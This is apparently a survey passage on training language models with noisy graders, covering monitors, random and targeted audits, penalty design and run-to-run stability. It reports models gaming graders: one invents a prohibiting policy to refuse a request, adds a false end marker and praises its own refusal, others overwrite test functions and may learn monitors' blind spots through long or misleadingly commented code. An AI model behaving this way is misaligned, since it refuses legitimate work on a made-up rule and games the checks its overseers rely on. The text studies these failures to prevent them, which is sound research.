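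The reference judge's scores rose throughout training with the two judges that had copied its reasoning, but a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B judge earned its scores through an elaborate hack. The model refused the request, invented a policy that prohibited it, added a false marker for the end of its answer, and then praised the refusal. All 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help.

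The hack also worked on GPT-4.1, a second judge from the same developer, OpenAI. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. On the test's harder prompts, the model scored only 39 per cent. A second judge can miss a hack if it shares the first one's weaknesses. Copying the reference judge's reasoning may have passed on some of those weaknesses, although Liu and colleagues did not test this directly.

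### Adding an imperfect monitor

A trainer can add a monitor that looks for hacks, but the monitor is also a grader and makes errors. Researchers tested how accurate it needs to be by training Qwen3 4B on LeetCode programming problems for 200 steps. A loophole let the model's programs replace the function that ran their tests. The untrained model almost never used the loophole. After training without a monitor, 79 per cent of its answers to new problems were hacks, and another 14 per cent were correct but used the loophole anyway.

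When a monitor flagged an answer as a suspected hack, the researchers either lowered its reward (a penalty) or left it out of the update (screening). With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it below 1 per cent. With imperfect monitors, most runs either avoided hacking or ended with it in roughly half of all answers. Hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

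The run that failed despite penalties shows how random errors can make hacking pay. Its monitor was right 90 per cent of the time, with errors that the researchers had added at random. A correct program earned 3.5, including 0.5 for its format, and an honest failure earned 0.5. A hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not, so its average reward was

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

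The model couldn't learn which hacks the monitor would miss, but hacking still got a higher average reward than failing honestly. If the reward for a caught hack had been −0.5 instead, the average reward for hacking would have been −0.1. However, a larger penalty also lowers the reward more for honest programs that the monitor flags by mistake.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor worked. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was right only 80 per cent of the time, yet the model did not learn to hack in any run that used its penalties. A language-model judge was right about half the time during training, but it caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks, and its penalties also gave some protection. However, the model learned less about programming because the judge penalised many honest answers. With screening, two of three runs using this judge ended in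 hacking.

In some runs the model may also have learned the monitor's weaknesses. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over the runs that ended in hacking but changed little in the others. In one run, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was often wrong. In another, hacks that escaped the classifier contained more code comments, including misleading ones. Each of these two habits appeared in only one or two runs, so the model may have developed them for other reasons.

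## Checking a random share of answers

A monitor has to read every answer, which limits how much time and compute it can use on each one. An audit runs a strong checker on only some of the accepted answers, so the checker can be a long test suite, a large model or a person. Rejected answers can't be hacks, so they need no audit. The trainer has to choose which accepted answers to audit and what reward to give any hack the audit catches.

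### Single answers, whole groups or a sample of tests

In the simplest design, the trainer audits each accepted answer with the same probability $q$. If the grader accepts 160 of the 256 answers in a batch and $q$ is 0.25, the trainer runs about 40 strong checks. The trainer can also draw whole groups at random and check every accepted answer in them. At the same $q$, this takes the same number of checks on average, but the trainer catches either all of the hacks in a group or none of them.

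Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the two designs give the same average update if the trainer uses the centred advantage. Let $a$ be the reward for a pass and $c$ the reward for a caught hack. A hack's average reward is $a+q(c-a)$ under either design. As with clustered grading errors, grouping the audits changes only how much individual updates vary. The result no longer holds if the trainer divides by the standard deviation, because that depends on how many of a group's hacks the audit catches together.

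For code, a trainer can also run a random subset of the tests on every program. Suppose the full suite has 105 tests and the trainer draws 20. A program that fails one of the 105 has an 81 per cent chance of passing all 20, and a program that fails five has a 34 per cent chance. A program that fails 50 will almost never pass. Sampling tests therefore catches badly broken programs but misses many with a rare bug. Drawing new tests each time stops a model from learning to satisfy one fixed subset. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a random subset gives the same average reward as the full suite.

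A trainer who audits only some answers still needs a reward for the others. Reinforcement-learning theory describes hidden rewards with a monitored Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action. The monitored version adds a monitor that determines whether the learner sees the reward and can have its own states and penalties. The learner still has to maximise the total reward, including the part it never sees.

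Every accepted answer has a true grade, but the trainer sees it only if the answer is audited. Otherwise the grade is missing. If the trainer fills in zero for missing grades and an honest failure earns 0.5, right answers that weren't audited score lower than honest failures. Leaving unaudited answers out of the update avoids this but discards most of the data. Most of the methods below let unaudited answers keep the ordinary grader's reward. Some hacks then get full marks, so the trainer has to compensate in how it treats the hacks it catches. Random audits also lose their effect if the model can tell which answers will be audited. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows this for audits of deployed systems.

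### The break-even penalty

Suppose a pass earns $a$, a failure earns $b$ and a caught hack earns $c$. A hack then earns $(1-q)a+qc$ on average, which is less than a failure earns only if

$$c<\frac{b-(1-q)a}{q}$$

With the rewards from the LeetCode experiment in the previous section, $a$ is 3.5 and $b$ is 0.5.

| Audit probability | A caught hack must earn less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 |
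| 0.33 | −5.6 |
| 0.2 | −11.5 |
| 0.1 | −26.5 |

Rarer audits need much larger penalties, which make the rewards vary more. At the break-even penalty, the standard deviation of a hack's reward is $(a-b)\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. This is 4.3 when the trainer audits a third of accepted answers and 9 when it audits a tenth.

Li and colleagues mostly use the penalty $c=2b-a$, which makes the reward for a caught hack as far below the reward for failing as the reward for passing is above it. In the LeetCode case, $c$ is −2.5. With this penalty, the average reward for hacking is $a-2q(a-b)$, which is lower than the reward for failing only if $q$ is above one half.

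On the LeetCode problems, a hack should be compared with a certain failure, even though an honest attempt sometimes succeeds, because a model can write a serious program and add the loophole in case it is wrong. If the program is right, it passes the audit and the model loses nothing. The loophole affects the reward only when the program is wrong, so the penalty deters adding it only if a hack earns less on average than a failure. If the model instead had to choose between hacking and trying honestly, and honest attempts succeeded 40 per cent of the time, the −2.5 penalty would deter hacking at any $q$ above 0.3.

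The calculations above use raw average rewards, and GRPO changes the result by dividing by the standard deviation. Consider a group in which every accepted answer is a hack with advantage $A$ and every other answer earns $b$. If the trainer audits the whole group and gives the hacks any single reward below $b$, their advantage becomes $-A$ however large the penalty is, because the division removes the size of the gap. The audit reverses the group's advantages, as Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flips do. If the trainer audits such groups with probability $q$, a hack's average advantage is $(1-2q)A$, which is negative only if $q$ is above one half. A larger penalty therefore can't make up for a lower audit probability in these groups. With the centred advantage, the size of the penalty matters, and the table gives the break-even value.

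If a caught hack earns $b$, like an honest failure, every answer in the audited group has the same reward and the group produces no update. The average advantage of a hack is then $(1-q)A$, so these audits weaken the push towards hacking in such groups but never reverse it.

### Steering the update with random audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to compute a correction separate from the rewards, which they leave unchanged. They audit each accepted answer with probability $q$ and use the hacks they catch to estimate $\hat h$, the direction of parameter change that makes hacks more likely. They use inverse-probability weighting, which weights each caught hack by $1/q$ to account for those the audits missed, much as Cai and colleagues scale up the results of their random rechecks.

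Moving against $\hat h$ could also make right answers less likely, since they often share features with hacks. Moya and colleagues therefore use the ordinary grades to estimate $\hat g$, the direction that makes acceptance more likely. They remove the part of $\hat h$ that lies along it:

$$v=\hat h-\frac{\hat g\cdot\hat h}{\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}\,\hat g$$

Each update then consists of the usual GRPO step and a step against $v$. For a small step with exact gradients, this projected correction doesn't change the overall acceptance rate. If the correction lowers the probability of hacks, it therefore raises the probability of right answers by the same amount, provided that the grader never rejects a right answer. Hacks become rarer overall only if the correction lowers their probability by more than the GRPO step raises it.

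Moya and colleagues tested the method on their digit-replacement task, in which the grader checks only the last two digits. Qwen2-0.5B answered 30.5 per cent of test prompts correctly before reinforcement learning. The table gives this percentage after 20 rounds, averaged over five seeds.

| Audit probability | Projected correction | Correction without the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
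| 0.5 | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| 0.25 | 95.2 | 96.1 |
| No audits | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept about 97 per cent of the gain from auditing all of them and took an average of 72 checks per run instead of 293. The projection made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0 per cent with the projection and 65.6 per cent without it.

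These results probably make sparse audits look better than they are. Moya and colleagues rescale every correction to be at least as long as the ordinary GRPO step, however few hacks the audit caught. The rescaling also cancels the $1/q$ weight, because that weight multiplies every caught hack equally. A sparse audit therefore gives a full-sized correction as long as it catches one hack, and hacks were common at the start. If 6 of the 16 answers in a batch are hacks, auditing each answer with a probability of one quarter catches at least one hack 82 per cent of the time. The model was also very small.

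Redrawing the audits at random seems to matter, since it leaves no hack permanently safe. When Moya and colleagues instead audited a fixed set of answers in their simulated choice problem, hacking stayed common if that set covered only a small share of the hacks.

Li and colleagues tried the projected correction on Countdown-Code, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes both the solution and the test that checks it, and it can cheat by replacing the target with the value of its own expression. Hacks rose to 64.8 per cent of answers late in training with the projected correction, but reached only 15.2 per cent when the correction was used without the projection. Li and colleagues point out that the ordinary reward still reinforces hacks at every step, and that the projection stops the correction from directly opposing that reward.

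This was a single run of a modified method. The original method made the model collapse within one step, so Li and colleagues changed how it measures directions, and Moya and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the changed version. The failure shows that the method doesn't transfer easily to training all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model, but it is weak evidence against the underlying idea.

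### Checking the groups with the fewest passes

Li and colleagues argue against spreading a limited number of checks at random. A hack has a larger advantage when few other answers in its group pass, so a check is more useful in such a group.

Suppose every accepted answer in two groups of 16 is a hack. The first group has 4 hacks with an advantage of 1.68 each, and the second has 12 with an advantage of 0.56 each. (Li and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so these advantages are slightly smaller than those in earlier examples.) The hacks' advantages add up to 6.7 in both groups, so both push towards hacking about equally hard, but reversing that push takes 4 checks in the first group and 12 in the second. A trainer with a budget of 4 checks can reverse the push from the first group, which cancels the push from the second. On average, a trainer who instead audits each group with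 a probability of one in four also uses 4 checks, but leaves half of the combined push in place.

Under their rule, the trainer checks whole groups in a batch, starting with those that have the fewest accepted answers, until it has checked a set share of all accepted answers. If the next group would exceed that share, a random draw decides whether to check it, with odds that keep the average share checked at the set level. Li and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the total advantage left on hacks, among designs that choose whole groups by their number of accepted answers and use one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with more accepted answers than in one with fewer.

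In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3 4B on the LeetCode problems with the test-replacing loophole. They started from a saved version that hacked in 24 per cent of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 groups of 16 answers per step. The problems' real tests served as the strong checker. The table covers the last ten steps and gives the range over three seeds, except for training without audits, which was run only once.

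| Accepted answers audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks | Answers with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 98% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% | 2–43% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% | 0–0.1% |
| A third, as single answers at random | −2.5 | 46–56% | 91–93% |
| A third, as whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36–52% | 84–95% |
| A third, from groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |

Targeted audits removed almost all hacking within about ten steps, while random audits with the same penalty left hacking near its level in the run without audits. On new test problems, 49 to 62 per cent of answers were hacks after training with random group audits, compared with at most 0.3 per cent after targeted audits. Accuracy on those problems was about the same after both kinds of audit.

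The targeted runs also used about half as many strong checks, 1,314 to 1,385 each, because the number of checks is a share of accepted answers and falls as hacks disappear. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 per cent of the targeted checks caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46 per cent of the random ones.

The last column shows why the break-even calculation compares a hack with a failure. In one run with random group audits, 43.4 per cent of answers from late in training were correct, and nearly all of these correct answers also contained the loophole. The model had learned to add it to correct programs, where an audit does not reduce the reward.

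Random audits predictably failed at these settings because the trainer audited only a third of accepted answers, while the break-even audit probability with a penalty of −2.5 is one half. The experiment shows that targeted audits can work at a rate where random audits with the same penalty can't be expected to. It doesn't show that random audits fail at higher rates.

Targeting audits did not reduce hacking when a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure. In single runs, Li and colleagues audited eight groups per step and gave caught hacks that reward, 0.5. Late hacking was 46 per cent when they audited the groups with the fewest passes and 42 per cent when they chose groups at random. Lowering the reward for caught hacks to −2.5 in the targeted run cut hacking to 0.04 per cent. A penalty of −0.25 was also enough in a single run under the budget rule, which fits the argument that the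 size of the penalty matters little after normalisation.

The comparison on Countdown-Code had a similar outcome. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 40 steps, starting from a version with 25 per cent hacks and auditing 28 per cent of accepted answers. In the only seed used to compare the two rules, late hacking was 50 per cent with random group audits and 0.08 per cent with targeted ones. Here, test accuracy was also 5.3 percentage points higher with targeted audits.

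### When audits are rare

Targeted checking has to cover enough answers to work. On the LeetCode problems, checking 20 per cent of accepted answers kept hacking late in training below 0.3 per cent in two seeds, but checking 10 per cent left it at 40 and 45 per cent. At 10 per cent, too few groups were audited for their corrections to outweigh the rewards for hacks in the other groups.

Li and colleagues then tried to make up for rare audits with a heavier penalty. With a 10 per cent audit budget, they gave caught hacks a reward of −11.5. Hacking fell to 2.0 per cent of answers around steps 16 to 20, so the penalty would have seemed to work if training had stopped at step 20. By steps 36 to 40, hacking had risen again to 10.2 per cent. When they continued the run with a fresh optimiser, it reached 44.9 per cent within ten steps. The restart may have contributed to the jump, but hacking was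 already rising.

Heavy penalties achieve little here because normalisation limits how negative an advantage can be. In a group of $K$ answers, an advantage can't fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt K$, or −3.75 for a group of 16. Li and colleagues avoided this limit by computing the normalised advantages first and then multiplying the change from the audit by 3.1. That kept late hacking at 0.04 per cent with the 10 per cent budget, but they ran it only once, for 40 steps.

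In another pair of runs, the trainer audited 40 per cent of groups at random and gave caught hacks −11.5, well below the break-even value of −4. Hacking persisted in both seeds, even though a hack earned −2.5 on average, against 0.5 for a failure. The normalised calculation predicts this result, because 40 per cent is below one half, but the raw averages do not. Auditing single answers with the same penalty and probability worked better, suppressing hacking in one seed and leaving 14 per cent late hacking in the other. When an audit catches only some of a group's hacks, the extreme penalty inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the positive advantages of the missed hacks.

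Li and colleagues predicted whether a design would work by adding up the advantages that hacks would receive under it at the start of a run. If the total was negative, they expected hacking to disappear. This prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The other three of those 16 runs ended between the thresholds for success and failure. Li and colleagues did not compare the prediction with a simpler rule, and many of the runs repeated the same few designs.

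The sign of the total was much more informative than its size. Li and colleagues devised a rule that could check part of a group and made the total more negative than their usual rule did. In a trial that started from step 120 of the original training, hacking ended at 48 per cent with the new rule and 31 per cent with the usual one. The usual rule had succeeded from step 80 with the same 20 per cent budget. Targeted audits may therefore need to start before hacking is widespread, because as it spreads, more hacks sit in groups where most answers pass, and the rule checks those groups last.

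### Corrections that are right on average but noisy

Random audits can reproduce the average effect of a full audit if the trainer enlarges the penalty in proportion. If $c$ is the reward a caught hack would get in a full audit, inverse-probability weighting gives it

$$a+\frac{c-a}{q}$$

In the Countdown-Code runs, a pass earned 1.2, the target average reward for a hack was −0.8 and $q$ was 0.28, so a caught hack earned −5.94. An uncaught hack earned 1.2, so the average reward for a hack was $0.28\times(-5.94)+0.72\times1.2=-0.8$. Setting the target to $b$ in the formula gives the break-even penalty.

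With the centred advantage, this method has the same average update as a full audit, but dividing by the standard deviation breaks that equality. Suppose a group of eight contains four hacks and four honest failures worth 0.2 each, and the audit catches one hack. That hack's reward of −5.94 accounts for most of the standard deviation, and its advantage is −2.42, close to the lowest possible value of −2.47 for a group of eight. The three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, while the failures get only +0.17 each. Averaged over all possible audits, the hacks' advantages roughly cancel, so the group hardly discourages hacking. A full audit would give each hack −0.94 and each failure +0.94.

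Another method corrects the advantages after normalisation. Let $A_i$ be an answer's advantage without an audit and $A_i^F$ its advantage after a full audit of the group. If the trainer audits the group with probability $q$, and $Z$ is 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, the corrected advantage is

$$\hat A_i=A_i+\frac{Z}{q}\,(A_i^F-A_i)$$

Its average is $A_i^F$, whether or not the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Its variance is $\frac{1-q}{q}(A_i^F-A_i)^2$, which can be large. In the group above, with $q=0.28$, each hack gets +0.94 when the trainer skips the group and −5.7 when the trainer audits it.

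Li and colleagues credit this correction to the blog post *Audit the Group, Not the Patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026). Sakib and colleagues measured the variance of several random audit schemes on recorded attempts by coding agents, without training a model. To reduce the variance, they direct more audits to groups with more passes, the opposite of Li and colleagues' rule. They wanted to estimate accurately what a full audit would give, while Li and colleagues wanted to reduce hacking as much as possible per check.

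Li and colleagues trained models with both corrections on Countdown-Code. These results are from one seed and give hacks and correct answers as shares of all answers in the last ten training steps. The target reward for a caught hack was −0.8 throughout.

| Audit design | Hacks | Correct | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accepted answer | 0.12% | 48.1% | 5,089 |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0.08% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
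| Inverse-probability weighting, centred advantage | 0.82% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Inverse-probability weighting, normalised advantage | 19.06% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Corrected advantages, every group equally likely | 2.19% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Corrected advantages, groups with fewer passes more likely | 0.27% | 44.7% | 1,498 |

Random audits can therefore suppress hacking at this budget if the trainer scales the correction properly, but the model learned less than with targeted audits. Over three seeds, test accuracy with targeted audits was 6.1 to 11.8 points higher than under inverse-probability weighting with the centred advantage. It was 8.0 to 11.5 points higher than under the corrected advantages when every group was equally likely to be audited.

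Part of the gap came from answers that hit the length limit, but doubling the limit for those answers made almost none of them correct. Normalisation doesn't explain the lead over inverse-probability weighting either. Targeted audits used the normalised advantage in this comparison, and they did even better with the centred advantage, though the answers grew longer.

On any given batch, the full audit has the same average update as the corrected advantages, without the randomness of choosing groups. If that average update caused the loss of accuracy, the full audit should have lost accuracy too, but it finished within about two points of targeted audits on test problems in all three seeds. The loss therefore seems to come from the noise in the correction and from which groups the trainer audits, although Li and colleagues could not determine which part of the noise causes it.

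The last row of the table supports this explanation. Making audits more likely in groups with fewer passes recovered 6.8 points on test problems and brought the model within 1.2 points of the targeted run. Li and colleagues chose those probabilities to reduce variance, which in their data meant auditing groups with fewer passes more often, whereas Sakib and colleagues favoured groups with more passes. The saving in strong checks is smaller than the table suggests, because the table leaves out the 5,250 used to find the probabilities, more than three times as many as the training run itself used.

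The harm from noise may also depend on the task. On the LeetCode problems, correcting the advantages of a random third of groups suppressed hacking in two of three seeds and left a hacking rate of 3.4 per cent in the third, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But accuracy barely changed even when half the answers were hacks, so a loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

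## Whether behaviour learned from a noisy grader is stable

In Li and colleagues' run with rare, heavy penalties, hacking had nearly vanished by step 20 but later returned. A good score at one point in training can also be misleading because the model may still be changing, another run with the same settings may turn out differently, or the learned behaviour may disappear when the reward changes.

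### Updates after a problem is solved

With a perfect grader, training on a problem stops once the model always gets it right. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) treats this as a drawback because GRPO stalls on such problems, but it also means that further training on a solved problem doesn't change the model.

If a grader sometimes rejects right answers, training can keep updating the model even when every answer in a group is right. With an FNR of 0.1, 81 per cent of groups with 16 right answers contain at least one rejection. The most likely outcome is a single rejection, which gives the rejected answer an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 an advantage of +0.26 each. Since all 16 answers are right, this update contains no information about correctness. It only pushes the model away from the wording or method that the rejected answer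 happened to use.

These pushes cancel on average, but they don't shrink as the model improves. In GRPO, the squared advantages in any group with mixed grades add up to the group size, so by that measure an update made only of noise is as large as one from an evenly split group with correct grades. Updates on solved problems average 81 per cent of that size, because 19 per cent of their groups contain no rejection. With the centred advantage, which doesn't magnify a lone rejection, they average 34 per cent. DAPO's rule of skipping unanimous groups doesn't help, because one false rejection makes a group look mixed.

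Larger groups make these updates more frequent but smaller. At the same FNR, 57 per cent of solved groups of eight contain a rejection, compared with nearly all solved groups of 64. If the gradients of different answers are similar in size and unrelated, the variance of the update is still about 78 per cent lower with groups of 64, because the update averages over more answers.

There is little sign so far that such updates degrade what a model has learned. When Plesner and colleagues flipped each rollout's grade independently with a probability of 10 per cent, two runs with Qwen3 8B had an average best score of 0.864 and an average final score of 0.863. A single run with GLM4 9B fell 3.1 points from its peak, but that model also fell 2.1 points with clean grades. Noise may have kept the scores below those of clean training without causing a later decline. If an update makes wrong answers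 more common, later updates from a grader with a positive $J$ tend to make them less common again.

When a grader's errors are systematic, accuracy can level off and then fall. Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiments with Dr. GRPO, which uses the centred advantage. With the grader that accepted near misses, accuracy levelled off, then slowly declined after about step 200 as the model wrote more answers that were close but wrong.

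### Drift when grades carry no information

When $J$ is zero, noise is all there is. In Rad and colleagues' simplest model, a single score $z$ sets the share of wrong answers $p$. Uninformative grades don't change $z$ on average, but each run still wanders. If $p$ has not moved far and few groups are unanimous, the standard deviation of $z$ after $T$ steps is roughly

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{T\,p(1-p)}{G}}$$

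where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the group size. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance.

Making groups four times as large halves the drift, and so does halving the learning rate for the same number of steps. A lower learning rate also slows real learning when the grades carry information, but more steps can make up for this, because real learning grows in proportion to the number of steps and drift only with its square root. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves real learning about the same and cuts the drift by about 29 per cent.

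A KL penalty changes the picture more. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the starting model is the only resting point when $J$ is zero. If the penalty removes a small fraction $\beta$ of the distance from the starting value of $z$ at each step, the spread stops growing and levels off at about

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{2G\beta}}$$

Making the penalty four times as strong halves the remaining drift, but it also limits what the model can learn from an informative grader.

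Rad and colleagues' runs at $J=0$ gained an average of 0.6 points across five seeds, which fits the theory. However, the spread between runs is a better test of drift than the average, because runs that drift in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

### How far repeated runs agree

Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flips allow this comparison at several noise levels. The table gives Qwen3 8B's scores at step 259. The model scored 0.487 before training.

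| Flip probability | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.884 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.883 | 0.019 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.885 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.871 | 0.006 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.812 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.347 | 0.371 |

With up to 30 per cent noise, the runs vary about as much as clean ones do, although three to six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. At 50 per cent, the results differ widely. Their average and standard deviation imply that at least one of the four runs finished at about 0.16 or lower, and at least one at about 0.53 or higher. The penalty for a missing code block stayed accurate, so this is not pure drift, but it shows how unreliable a single run can be when the test results carry no information.

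Systematic errors seem to lead to more repeatable outcomes. Egashira and colleagues ran their main experiments with three seeds, and each flaw led to the same kind of outcome every time. Reward levels varied somewhat, especially when the grader had systematic false positives. This repeatability makes sense, since a consistent error pushes every run in the same direction.

Variation between runs is large enough to affect comparisons between graders. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a model twice on a mixture of maths and chat prompts, changing only the random seed. The two runs differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang found when 10 per cent of the answer keys were wrong is smaller than either difference. Comparisons early in training are even less reliable. After one pass through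 the data, runs with different rewards scored from 7.3 to 73.2 on the programming test HumanEval, mostly because some had learned the answer format sooner. By the fifth pass, their code and maths scores were similar.

A model's habits can vary between runs even more than its accuracy does. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each, and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The scores were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. A researcher with only one run of each could have concluded that either reward was the better one, depending on the seeds.

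### Late collapse with and without noise

Some unreliable rewards work well at first and fail later. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded answers that matched the model's own majority vote. Early in training, this worked as well as or better than training on correct answers on three benchmarks. Later the reward kept rising, but its agreement with the correct grades and the model's test accuracy both fell. Training collapsed in every configuration tested. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

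A late decline doesn't prove that the grader was at fault. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.658 to 0.505 in Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, and fell less, from 0.651 to 0.542, in their single run with 10 per cent whole-group noise. *RPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative to standard GRPO, trained 1.5B and 7B models for four passes. With GRPO, the 7B model's answers suddenly became much shorter at around step 200, and the 1.5B model's accuracy dropped by 8.6 per cent. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes abrupt collapses in models that learn to use search tools, even with rule-based rewards for the final answer.

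Researchers disagree about what causes training to collapse. According to *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), they most often blame a mismatch between the model that wrote the answers and the updated model. Others blame strong penalties on failed answers that the model rarely gives. A noisy grader also penalises correct answers when it wrongly rejects them, so noise could plausibly make training collapse sooner. Showing that it did would require comparison with a noise-free run of the same length.

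A model can also settle on poor behaviour and stay there. In *RLNVR* (2025), a model trained with GRPO on real-world feedback wrote varied answers for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight answers in a group were the same title followed by a link. They earned identical rewards, so the updates stopped and the rewards could no longer move the model away from that answer. Avoiding penalties may have made the answers more alike until they were identical. This explanation is simpler than the suggestion in *RLNVR* that the model found zero gradients "safe", since a zero gradient earns no reward.

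### Intermittent reward in animals and people

A grader with a false negative rate of 0.5 rewards correct answers only half the time. Animals and people rewarded only some of the time often keep up a behaviour longer after rewards stop than those rewarded every time, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. If it also occurred in language models, behaviour learned from a noisy grader would be harder to remove than behaviour learned from an accurate one.

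Experiments on the effect have two phases. During acquisition, one group receives a reward for every correct response and another for only some. During extinction, the rewards stop and the researchers measure how long the behaviour lasts. *Affective–associative two-process theory* traces this work to experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, including those of Mowrer and Jones and of Jenkins and Rigby. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports a later experiment in which children learned a rule about the order of responses.

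| Reward during learning | Correct while rewards continued | Correct after rewards stopped |
|---|---|---|
| After every correct response | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| After only some correct responses | 65.7% | 58.7% |

The children who were rewarded every time learned faster, but their performance fell by 23.5 points when the rewards stopped, compared with 7.0 points for the other children. The difference between these falls exaggerates the effect, because the other children were scoring lower when the rewards stopped, but they still finished 7.3 points ahead.

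One explanation is that a learner stops after missing a certain number of expected rewards. If every response normally earns a reward, the learner misses ten rewards after ten unrewarded responses. If only one in four does, it takes 40 responses to miss as many. A related explanation is that intermittent reward makes a change harder to notice. If every response earns a reward, ten unrewarded responses in a row never occur, but if each response has a one in four chance of reward, any given ten have a 6 per cent chance of all going unrewarded. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* formalises a version of this idea, in which the learner infers which hidden situation it is in and changes its behaviour when that belief shifts.

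Other explanations concern what the learner associates with going unrewarded, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises two. In frustration theory, an animal that receives intermittent rewards learns to keep responding while it anticipates frustration. In sequential theory, it learns that a series of unrewarded responses eventually leads to a reward. *Avian Emotions* adds that when trials follow each other closely, the memory of the previous trial can act as a cue. An animal that has always received rewards has never learned to respond after an unrewarded trial.

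The effect occurs in many species, but not all. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes toads that learned to cross a runway to reach a pool of water. Those that could use the pool on every trial learned faster and took longer to stop crossing once access ended. The paper attributes this reversed effect to habit, which grows stronger with each reward.

### Why withdrawing all reward changes nothing in GRPO

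Most of these explanations require a learner that remembers or expects rewards. In ordinary GRPO training, rewards never appear in the model's input. The training program uses them only to update the model's parameters.

GRPO also rules out the simplest form of extinction, in which a behaviour fades because it is no longer rewarded. If the grader starts giving every answer zero, all answers in a group get the same grade, so the grades produce no update. This holds whether the earlier grades were clean or noisy. The behaviour may still change, because a KL penalty would pull the model back towards the starting model, and training on other problems changes the same parameters.

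Removing the group comparison wouldn't restore extinction. In PPO, a second network predicts the reward, so after rewards dropped, answers would at first fall short of the prediction and receive negative advantages. But if all answers to a prompt fall short by the same amount, the average update is zero, for the same reason that it is zero with coin-flip rewards. An animal gives up partly because responding takes effort and it could do something else, whereas training moves a language model away from an answer, on average, only if some other answer earns more.

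An artificial agent can show the effect if it has access to its reward history. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a simulation by Redish and colleagues in which an agent used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart, and its behaviour lasted longer after partial reinforcement. No published experiment appears to have compared how long language models' behaviour lasts after continuous rewards stop and after intermittent rewards stop.

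### When a new reward replaces the old one

Developers are more likely to replace a reward than to withdraw it. GRPO can then unlearn the old behaviour only if the model sometimes does something else. Suppose clean grades have raised the probability of an old answer to 99.9 per cent, while noisy grades have raised it only to 95 per cent. If the new reward favours any other answer, a group of 16 samples contains at least one such answer 1.6 per cent of the time after training on clean grades and 56 per cent of the time after training on noisy ones. On these figures, the model trained on noisy grades would be easier to change. This is the opposite of the partial reinforcement extinction effect and closer to the toads' behaviour.

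*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) provides some evidence on replacing a poor reward. It took models trained on intrinsic rewards, which measure properties such as the model's certainty instead of checking its answers, and trained them for 40 more steps with GRPO. The table gives the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for each switching point.

| Earlier reward based on | Switched at step 50 | Switched at step 105 |
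|---|---|---|
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Trajectory entropy | 14.3% | 13.9%, then fell to 12.9% |

Most of the models recovered, including one whose reasoning had shrunk to about four tokens. The exception was the model switched late from trajectory entropy. The paper suggests that its answers had become too alike for GRPO to find better ones. The differences are only about a point, so this is weak evidence about exactly when a model becomes hard to retrain.

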